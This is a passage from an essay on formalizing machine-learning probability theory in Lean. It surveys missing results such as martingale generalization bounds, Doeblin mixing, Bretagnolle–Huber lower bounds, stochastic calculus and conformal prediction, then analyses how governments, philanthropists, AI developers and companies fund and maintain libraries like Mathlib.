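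Much of the second year's theory already exists in other Lean repositories. The developers still have good reason to include it, because they want general definitions that people have checked and AI agents can safely use. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean formalization of *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial $m$-Set Bandits* (2026), separate instances of the same model compared it with the manuscript, and the human authors reviewed the instances' reports. If the proofs had used trusted definitions of an environment and of regret, there would have been less to compare.

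The second-year plan also includes formalizing a wide range of papers from the main machine learning conferences, or reporting on whether that is feasible. This would show the gaps far better than anyone's list, because it would record what stopped each attempt.

### The gaps that matter most

Six gaps seem to block the most guarantees. Their order here is a judgement, and someone who works on image generators would probably put stochastic differential equations first.

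A system that recommends videos or controls a machine influences the data it later learns from. For such data, Mathlib's Azuma–Hoeffding inequality can handle a single model chosen in advance. The Rademacher bounds in Lean cover whole classes of models, but only for independent data. Nobody seems to have formalized the combination, which Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari proved on paper. For any random sequence Z₁, Z₂, … and any class F of bounded functions, under mild measurability conditions,

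E[ sup over f in F of | (1/n)·Σ ( f(Zₖ) − E[f(Zₖ) | Z₁, …, Zₖ₋₁] ) | ] ≤ 2Q.

Q is a version of Rademacher complexity in which an opponent picks each example after seeing the earlier random signs. Ordinary symmetrization fails here because exchanging one example with a copy can change the distribution of all later examples.

Mathlib has the conditional expectations and Markov kernels for this theorem, and Lean Machine Learning has a suitable model of the interaction. The closest existing result is probably a PAC-Bayes bound in FormalSLT, which allows the learner to choose its distribution over models after seeing the run so far. According to Reservoir, this bound covers the risk at each step given the past, but not the risk after deployment.

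Guarantees about later behaviour require a process to forget where it started. This is called mixing, and a classical theorem of Doeblin gives a simple condition for it. Let κ be the Markov kernel for one step, and suppose that some number c > 0 and some probability measure ν satisfy

κ(s)(B) ≥ c·ν(B)

for every state s and every measurable set B. Then the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, meaning one that a further step leaves unchanged. After n steps, the probability that the chain is in any given set differs from the stationary probability by at most (1 − c)ⁿ. In Degenne's weather example, tomorrow is good with probability at least 0.4 and bad with probability at least 0.2, whatever today's weather, so c can be 0.6. After five days the difference is at most 0.4⁵, or about 0.01.

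Error rates for reinforcement learning from a single long run depend on results about Markov chains. Mathlib has Markov kernels and their composition, and agents on Prove2Me are working on the central limit theorem for Markov chains. FormalSLT can already bound the long-run risk if the user either knows how fast the chain mixes or can list finitely many candidate chains and has data from every state.

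Without such knowledge, the error bounds on an estimated chain are wider. For a queue with 24 states, FormalSLT's generic bound divides its allowed failure probability among 4,608 numbers. At 95% confidence, this division would nearly double the margin of error in a bound like Hoeffding's.

Lower bounds show that no algorithm can do better than some limit, so researchers know when to stop looking. Many follow from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. If a test tries to tell two distributions P and Q apart, and A is the event that it decides for Q, then

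P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½·exp(−KL(P, Q)).

The left-hand side is the sum of the probabilities of the two mistakes. Suppose we want to tell whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.6, with this sum at most 0.1. The divergence must then be at least ln 5, or about 1.61. Each flip contributes about 0.0204, so no method can succeed with fewer than 79 flips. A similar argument shows that the regret of any bandit algorithm that performs reasonably on all problems must grow at least in proportion to ln n, so UCB's bound grows at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor.

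For bandits, the proof adds up the divergence over a whole run, and the chain rule for Markov kernels is designed for this. But in October 2025, most of Degenne's work on divergences was still outside Mathlib. Wei and colleagues' lower bounds hold in the limit of large samples, so they don't give a numerical bound for 79 flips.

Reinforcement learning has advanced further. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Shangtong Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning converges with probability 1, which the FormalML team had left as future work in 2022. The proof allows data from consecutive steps of one Markov chain. It also covers linear temporal difference learning, which estimates the long-run reward of a fixed way of acting as a weighted sum of features.

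Both proofs use the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Let Vₙ, αₙ, βₙ and γₙ be non-negative quantities determined by the history up to step n, with

E[Vₙ₊₁ | history] ≤ (1 + αₙ)·Vₙ + βₙ − γₙ.

If the αₙ and the βₙ have finite sums, then with probability 1 Vₙ converges and the γₙ also have a finite sum. In the earlier example of estimating a mean m by stochastic gradient descent with step sizes aₙ, let Vₙ be (xₙ − m)². Its expected next value is (1 − aₙ)²Vₙ + aₙ²σ², which gives αₙ = aₙ², βₙ = aₙ²σ² and γₙ = 2aₙVₙ. The sum of aₙVₙ is therefore finite. Since the aₙ have an infinite sum, the limit of Vₙ must be 0.

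This argument requires a quantity that tends to shrink. Actor–critic methods adjust a way of acting and an estimate of its value together, often at different speeds, and finding one such quantity for both can be hard. Researchers often show instead that the iterates of xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ·(h(xₙ) + noise) follow the solutions of the differential equation dx/dt = h(x). If the iterates stay bounded and every solution of the equation settles stably at x*, then xₙ converges to x*. Mathlib has theorems on the existence and uniqueness of solutions and on how fast two solutions can drift apart, but Zhang found that it does not yet make such proofs easy, so he used a shrinking quantity instead. Actor–critic methods are in the third year of the Lean Machine Learning roadmap, and proving that they converge will probably require the differential equation method.

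Diffusion models generate images by reversing a process that gradually turns data into noise. In a common version, the forward process is the stochastic differential equation

dX = −X dt + √2 dB,

where B is Brownian motion. Reversing it requires the gradient of ln pₜ, where pₜ is the density of X at time t, and a neural network s supplies an approximation. If the process runs until time T, then under suitable conditions the divergence between the data distribution and the model's output is at most

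KL(p_T, N) + ∫ E[‖s(X, t) − ∇ln pₜ(X)‖²] dt, with the integral from 0 to T,

where N is the standard normal distribution. The network's average squared error therefore controls the quality of the samples, apart from the error of taking finite steps. The proof uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares two such processes with different drifts.

No proof assistant appears to have stochastic calculus yet. Brownian paths are so irregular that the integral ∫ f dB can't be defined in the usual way. Itô defined it first for functions that are constant over short time intervals, and showed that the expected square of the integral equals the expectation of ∫ f² dt. This equation allows the definition to be extended to more general functions, much as Mathlib extends the Bochner integral and conditional expectation. According to *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*,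 Mathlib already has the filtrations, adapted processes, martingales and stopping times that the construction needs. Itô's formula, existence theorems for stochastic differential equations and Girsanov's theorem would come after the integral.

Conformal prediction is the last of the six and probably the easiest to formalize. It adds a margin of error to the predictions of any model, including a large neural network. The method uses the model's absolute errors on n labelled examples that played no part in training. It assumes that these examples and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The model's error on the next example is then at most the k-th smallest of the n errors with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 99 examples, the 95th smallest error gives a margin that holds with probability at least 95%. This probability is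 an average over all examples, and the margin can fail much more often for some groups.

The proof needs only that the new example is equally likely to have any rank, so Mathlib should already contain all the prerequisites. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, which covers the usual setting.

### Three reasons why a theorem is unavailable

For conformal prediction and stochastic differential equations, somebody has to write the formal proofs for what seems to be the first time. The same goes for optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the cost of turning one into the other. The distance W(P, Q) is the smallest possible expected distance between X and Y, over all joint distributions in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. If a model's loss changes by at most L·d between examples a distance d apart, then its expected loss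 under Q is at most

its expected loss under P + L·W(P, Q).

An email provider could use this to extend a guarantee to cover spammers who change their habits slightly. The inequality follows almost immediately from the definition and does not need the subject's harder theorems, such as Kantorovich's duality.

More often, a formal proof exists but another project can't easily use it. For example, FormalSLT and StatsMLlib use different versions of Lean. FormalSLT has the PAC-Bayes bounds, and StatsMLlib has the matrix Bernstein inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random matrices strays from its expectation. StatsMLlib also has its own singular value decomposition, whose slow review in Mathlib had annoyed a user in the chat.

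*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (November 2026) is about regression with data that keep arriving. Its algebra and regret bounds have Lean proofs, including a bound for Hedge, a method that weights experts by their past performance. Most of its probability arguments are still proved only on paper, as are the Davis–Kahan bounds, which limit how far a matrix's eigenvectors turn when the matrix changes slightly. StatsMLlib lists Davis–Kahan results. Lean Machine Learning plans to cover prediction with expert advice, so its contributors may well prove the Hedge bound again.

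A theorem in another proof assistant is even harder to reuse. Vandikas and Sotoudeh's *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4* needed more than 8,000 lines for a theory of random functions that has been in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs since 2022. The Lean version generalizes parts of the theory but has no counterpart to the Bayesian regression in the Isabelle entry.

Agents can make proofs easier to reuse if their instructions require it. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes SOptLib, a Lean library for stochastic optimization that is built from finished proofs about algorithms. Agents take a lemma from a proof, generalize it, and rebuild the proof with the general version, leaving the theorem and its definitions unchanged. The rebuilt proof shows that the general lemma is strong enough for at least one real use. SOptLib also records failed approaches and the conditions under which each result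 can be reused, which should help with the kind of search that Miyahara's and Bhattacharyya's duplicate work shows to be difficult.

For large neural networks, the mathematics itself is missing. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly chosen labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. The Rademacher complexity of such a flexible class is near 1, so the Rademacher theorem limits the gap between training and true averages only to about 2. That is the largest gap possible for values between −1 and 1, so the bound is valid but uninformative. PAC-Bayes and compression arguments do give informative bounds for some large networks, though usually for a compressed or randomized version of the network, and with a guaranteed error well above the test error.

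The third year of Lean Machine Learning's roadmap includes deep Q-learning and generalization in deep learning. Contributors can formalize the definitions and the existing bounds. But Q-learning can diverge when a function with adjustable weights, even a linear one, replaces its table, and the known convergence theorems for neural networks rely on restrictive assumptions. For a network that is already trained, fresh test data still give a much tighter guarantee than the theory, as they did for MLCert's networks.

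## Who pays for the libraries and who should

Employers have paid for most of the probability theory in the formal libraries through the salaries of researchers who chose to work on it. Hölzl wrote Isabelle's measure theory as a doctoral student at the Technical University of Munich. Degenne works for Inria, France's public research institute for computer science, and Affeldt works for AIST, a Japanese public research institute. IBM Research ran the FormalML project, and Amazon paid for SampCert. Many other contributors gave their own time, including the volunteers who moved Mathlib to Lean 4.

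Nobody seems to have added up what this work cost. Gifts and grants are easier to trace because funders announce them, but they are recent, and most are for Lean.

### The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team that spends a limited number of years building something researchers need but no university or company is likely to build. Lean FRO (2023) announced its founding on 25 July 2023 with a five-year mission, which ends in mid-2028. Its first donors were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. The charity Founders Pledge followed within a year, and by then Lean FRO had hired eleven people.

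The Lean FRO works on the language and its tools rather than on theorems, but its work affects how much work a library needs. In its first-year review, it reported that slowdowns and technical debt in Mathlib had led it to redesign parts of Lean and hire more experts. According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), the memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from 6 to 3 gigabytes in 2025. De Moura also promised that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library. A stable Lean could save Mathlib's contributors a good deal of repair work.

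In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, half to the Lean FRO and half to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes the Lean FRO's half as money for making Lean easier to use and for connecting formal proofs with ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean FRO is spending its $5 million over three years on a team of five engineers, whose projects include a browser-based editor and tools for writing papers and documentation. If that money covers all the team's costs, each engineer costs about $333,000 a year.

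Mathlib's half of the money paid for the Mathlib Initiative. The Initiative is legally a program of Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, but could later become independent. The nonprofit handles payroll, hiring and legal questions. In the chat thread about the announcement, Massot called this help "100% required", saying that nobody in the Lean community was competent to do such work or even willing to learn it.

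Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement focused mainly on expanding Mathlib's coverage, but the Initiative's first-year roadmap put the review backlog first. The Initiative also planned to organize Mathlib's documentation and build tools for extracting AI training data. At the Lean FRO's cost per person, $5 million pays for 15 years of one person's work. Some of the staff divide their time between the Initiative and other jobs. For example, the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page lists Adam Topaz as both a senior manager at the Initiative and an assistant professor at the University of Alberta.

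### Grants for mathematics with AI

The largest source of grants is the AI for Math Fund, which XTX Markets founded and Renaissance Philanthropy manages. It started in December 2024 with $9.2 million. According to UCLA, it received 280 submissions, and XTX increased the fund to $18 million, which went to 29 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million in March 2026, for a total of $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants and $3 million is for smaller grants and building up the field.

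Most of this money buys tools and data. The University of East Anglia received $362,000 for a joint project with MIT to connect Mathlib to a database of more than a billion facts from number theory. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes an AI assistant for Isabelle users. The project's funding does not cover new entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs or repairs to old ones. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* lists one winning project on documentation for Mathlib and none with probability or statistics in its title, though a project with a general title could still include some probability.

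The US National Science Foundation pays for ICARM, an institute at Carnegie Mellon University that opened in September 2025. *From Proof to Program* (Johndrow) lists shared infrastructure among the institute's aims and names Jeremy Avigad, who led the proof of the central limit theorem in Isabelle, among its leaders. A month after it opened, the institute helped run a week-long workshop on formalizing partial differential equations in Lean (Roberts 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). The US defense research agency DARPA is also funding 13 teams to build an AI collaborator for mathematicians.

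In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) launched a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the total includes both money and other resources. The effort will support workshops, conferences and other activities in which researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. OpenAI is contributing $5 million. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) that Anthropic is also contributing $5 million, partly as computing power and access to Claude.

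| Source of money | Amount | Date | Library upkeep | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerko, to the Mathlib Initiative | $5 million | July 2025 | Yes, mainly through review | Only as part of Mathlib |
| Gerko, to the Lean FRO | $5 million | July 2025 | Indirectly, through better tools | No |
| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | December 2024 to March 2026 | A little, through documentation | In no title from the first round |
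| National Science Foundation, to ICARM | Not found | September 2025 | Possibly, through infrastructure | Not found |
| Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic | $15 million, partly in kind | October 2026 | Not a stated purpose | Not a stated purpose |

The known amounts add up to $56.5 million, of which about 9% is for Mathlib itself and none is specifically for probability. If the Lean Machine Learning library needed three full-time people for the three years of its roadmap, it would cost about $3 million at the Lean FRO's rate, which is three times the largest grant the AI for Math Fund offers.

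Funders of AI safety have an interest in proofs about learning systems. In Britain, two public bodies might pay for them, the research agency ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme looks for ways to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. Neither body is among the donors de Moura lists for the Lean FRO, and the Mathlib Initiative thanks only Gerko. There seems to be no public record of either body paying for a shared probability library. But both support academic research, so they may have paid for some of this work through a grant to a university group.

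### Why users do not pay for theorems

A theorem in an open library is a public good, because one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else and the library's licence lets everybody use it for free.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 users would each gain $2,000 from having a certain theorem in Mathlib and that formalizing it costs $60,000. The total benefit is $100,000, so the work is worth doing. But a user who paid for it alone would lose $58,000. If all 50 shared the cost equally, each would pay $1,200 and gain $800 overall. Any one of them would gain more by letting the others pay, since the theorem will be free once it exists. If enough users reason this way, nobody formalizes it.

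The economist Paul Samuelson stated the general condition for the right amount of a public good in 1954. Let MBᵢ(q) be what user i gains from the q-th theorem, and let MC(q) be the cost of adding it. The library has the right size when

MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + ··· + MB₅₀(q) = MC(q).

A shared library is a public good, so a theorem is worth adding if its total benefit to all users at least covers its cost, whereas someone buying an ordinary good such as coffee compares the price only with their own benefit. Suppose that users formalize the most useful theorems first, that the q-th theorem is worth $4,000 − $100·q to each of the 50 users, and that each theorem costs $60,000. The total benefit of the q-th theorem equals its cost at q = 28, so the library should have 28 theorems. Users acting alone would pay for none, because even the first is worth only $3,900 to any one of them.

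A single user with a large enough stake can solve the problem. If one company would gain $70,000 from the theorem, it will pay the whole $60,000, and everyone else can use the result. Amazon was probably in this position with SampCert, since it sells a service that depends on exact noise. Basic results about product measures or conditional expectations help many people a little, so a single user rarely has enough at stake to fund them.

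The theorem also has to be kept working after it is formalized. At an interest rate of 5%, paying $1,000 a year forever is equivalent to paying $20,000 now. Upkeep of $1,000 a year therefore raises the theorem's total cost from $60,000 to $80,000, which is still less than the $100,000 it is worth to its 50 users. If upkeep is $3,000 a year, the total cost is $120,000, and the theorem isn't worth formalizing.

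Once the theorem exists, however, the original $60,000 has already been spent, so it makes sense to spend $3,000 a year to preserve a benefit of $5,000 a year, even though the project as a whole was a mistake. A funder who pays only for construction can therefore leave maintainers with a cost that nobody considered when the work began. The AI for Math Fund's 2026 grants cover 12 to 24 months of work, whereas Mathlib's maintainers promise to maintain accepted code indefinitely.

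Upkeep is also harder to fund than new theorems, because a new theorem gives its author a paper and its funder something to announce, while a month spent repairing old proofs doesn't visibly change the library.

### Governments and universities

Taxes are the usual way to pay for a public good, because people can't avoid them by waiting for somebody else to contribute. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the US government to spend $112.5 million over five years on what it calls the Infinity Project. Mathematics institutes would compete for the money. The winners would formalize all of mathematics, train AI agents on the results, and show how formal proofs can help science and computer security.

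IFP argues that companies are unlikely to do this themselves because mathematics makes innovations possible but has "no direct value" of its own, and because the project would need experts from every part of mathematics, who would have to trust whoever organized it. The proposed budget is about twice the total of the known sums in the table. IFP expects companies, universities and existing government programs to cover a substantial part of it.

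Governments are slow, and this field is changing quickly. IFP's The Infinity Project relies on experts to translate mathematical statements into Lean by hand so that AI models can learn from the examples. Since it was published, AI agents have formalized Fermat's Last Theorem with little human help. A five-year contract on those terms would already need changes, although experts would still have to check definitions and statements.

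Slow funding matters less for upkeep, which needs a funder who will still be paying in twenty years, and governments are good at that. The National Science Foundation supports several mathematics institutes, and the one in Berkeley that helped with the Lean workshop opened in 1982. IFP also asks for money to sustain the work after the first five years. Public money is probably the best way to maintain a library, even if other funders pay for most of its new theorems.

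Governments can free ride too. People all over the world use Mathlib, so each country could leave the funding to others. A large country may still benefit enough to justify paying the whole cost itself, but smaller countries would have little reason to go first.

Universities could help without a new budget, since they already employ many of the maintainers. A Harvard CMSA report recommends that hiring and promotion committees give credit for formalization and for contributing to and maintaining open projects. A lecturer at a department that did this could count a month of library repairs toward promotion. The report also calls for lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with mathematicians guiding them.

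### Philanthropists

Donors can act quickly. Gerko's gift became public on 24 July 2025, and the Mathlib Initiative's first-year plan started in October. Donors can also choose projects because nobody else will pay for them. Renaissance Philanthropy says the AI for Math Fund supports work that is important for the field but that no single academic or industrial laboratory has an incentive to do.

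The obvious risk is dependence on one person. Gerko's gifts and the fund his firm founded account for $41.5 million of the $56.5 million in the table, and he is the only sponsor the Mathlib Initiative names. If he lost interest, the Initiative would have to find another donor or stop paying reviewers, whom contributors might by then rely on. The Lean FRO is less exposed because it has several donors, but its five-year term will also end. Its mission statement includes steering Lean towards "long-term self-sustainability" but does not identify a source of income.

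Chris Hughes raised a different worry in the Lean community's chat. Because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name, Hughes thought many people would assume that it ran the library instead of the maintainers. The Initiative has since opened a public list where anyone can propose work for it, and promises to consider every proposal, though not to reply to each one. Users can now influence what the donation pays for, although this doesn't make the money last longer.

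At the 5% return assumed above, a $20 million endowment would pay for three people indefinitely at the Lean FRO's cost per person. The $20 million is less than the AI for Math Fund has already committed to projects that mostly end within two years. If the return after inflation were only 3%, the endowment would need to be about $33 million. The donor would also have to accept that most of the results would be invisible.

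### AI developers

AI developers have two reasons to pay for the libraries. They benefit from them, because they can train models on formal proofs and use Lean to check the models' output. They also cause some of the costs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a single sign error and revised 14 others, as 凤凰网 reports. About 42% of the main results came with Lean code. Mathematicians have to check the rest themselves or formalize the proofs.

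The same article cites Terence Tao's view that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance, and that people may not be able to check and understand them fast enough. On this view, the $15 million pays for some of the extra work that the developers helped to create.

Some mathematicians resent the arrangement. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Critics can also point out that whoever pays for workshops and standards may influence which questions the field takes seriously. Access to Claude is useful only for work that uses Claude, so this part of the support favours AI-based projects even if nobody at Anthropic intends it to.

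The partners can reply that the Simons Foundation will oversee the awards and choose among proposals. This puts some distance between the companies and the recipients, but it helps the libraries only if applicants propose library work and the foundation accepts it.

Donating cash to the Mathlib Initiative would probably be better. The money could pay people and reduce the Initiative's dependence on Gerko. The donor would gain little influence over the library, because the maintainers would still decide what enters it. A developer might object that its competitors would benefit just as much from a better Mathlib, which is again the free-rider problem. The joint commitment in October shows that two competitors can at least agree to pay at the same time.

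### Companies that use proofs

De Moura lists Amazon Web Services, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Lean's industrial users. A consortium of such companies could split the cost of the results they need. The closest existing example is CSLib, a Lean library for computer science supported by Amazon Web Services, Google DeepMind and academic partners. It covers algorithms, models of computation and methods for verifying code.

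IFP's argument that industry won't pay for mathematics is strongest when there are many small users, because a few large ones are easier to organize. If five companies would each gain $30,000 from the $60,000 theorem, they can sign an agreement to pay $12,000 each that takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refuses then saves $12,000 but loses a theorem worth $30,000 to it.

This arrangement is weak because the other four companies may not stick to the condition. If one company refuses, the remaining four could pay $15,000 each and still gain $15,000 each, so the fifth may expect them to go ahead without it. Companies that work together repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because the others can leave a free rider out of next year's decisions about what to formalize.

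A consortium would also fund what its members need. CSLib is close to the software these companies write. For probability, members might pay for privacy guarantees or the concentration inequalities behind a product's error rates. They would have less reason to pay for martingale theory or tidying up old definitions, although the theorems they want depend on both. A consortium is therefore better suited to funding particular results than to maintaining a whole library. A membership fee with a fixed share for upkeep would help, if the companies accepted it.

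### What cheap AI proofs change

AI has weakened one part of the case for funding. If an agent can formalize the example theorem for $1,000 instead of $60,000, any one of the 50 users would gain by paying for it alone, so no grant or consortium is necessary. Someone could conclude that funders should wait, since the cost of proofs will keep falling.

This is probably right for many individual theorems. But if all 50 users order their own version, together they spend $50,000 on something that would cost $1,000 to produce once, and their versions may use different definitions. Similarly, several teams proved Dudley's bound separately for the statistical libraries of 2026. Making the results fit together takes agreement on definitions, and no single user gains enough from that agreement to organize it.

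As proofs get cheaper, checking what they state becomes a larger share of the cost. Suppose that an expert needs a day, at $1,000, to confirm that a theorem's statement and definitions mean what they should. This was a minor expense when the proof cost $60,000, but it is half the total when the proof costs $1,000. The check matters because a complete proof can still have a wrong statement, as with the badly placed constants in Zhang and colleagues' regression theorem. Cheaper proofs are therefore a reason to spend less on writing proofs and more on the people who check statements and choose definitions. Cheaper proofs may also increase the total cost of upkeep, because there will be far more code to maintain, though AI agents could do many of the repairs.

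Contributors to Tau Ceti currently pay for the AI that writes their code, and the project pays for initial checks and reviews of individual contributions, although its developers say they "don't really have a budget even for this". Contributors can also run the official review program on their own AI subscriptions. The developers want large contributors to eventually cover the cost of AI reviews for the whole library by donating money or computing, or by running reviews on their own models. Small contributors would then get reviews for free.

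Charging large contributors for reviews, including reviews of small contributors' work, is a sensible way to divide the bill. Reviewing is less of a public good than a finished theorem, because each pull request needs its own review and so adds to the cost. A charge makes large contributors take that cost into account. Subsidizing small contributors needn't be expensive. If a review costs $10 and large contributors account for 900 of every 1,000 reviews, they would pay $10,000 instead of $9,000, or about $11.11 for each of their own.

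If a company contributes computing by running reviews on its own models, the same model is more likely to write and review its code. The public rubrics limit how far the company could lower the standard, but the model may still miss the same errors in review that it missed when writing. Tau Ceti could require another company's model to review each contributor's code, or accept only money, not computing, from the largest contributors.

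The plan also leaves a barrier for researchers who can't afford the AI that writes the code. Tau Ceti's developers admit they are not sure how to address this, but they mention public and private funding, cheaper models and open-weight models as possibilities.

The plan also includes no pay for the experts who write Tau Ceti's roadmaps or for the Mathlib contributors whose designs it adopts. Donations could go to the organizations behind the project, including the Mathlib Initiative, which already employs reviewers, but the proposal is to spend the money on AI reviews.
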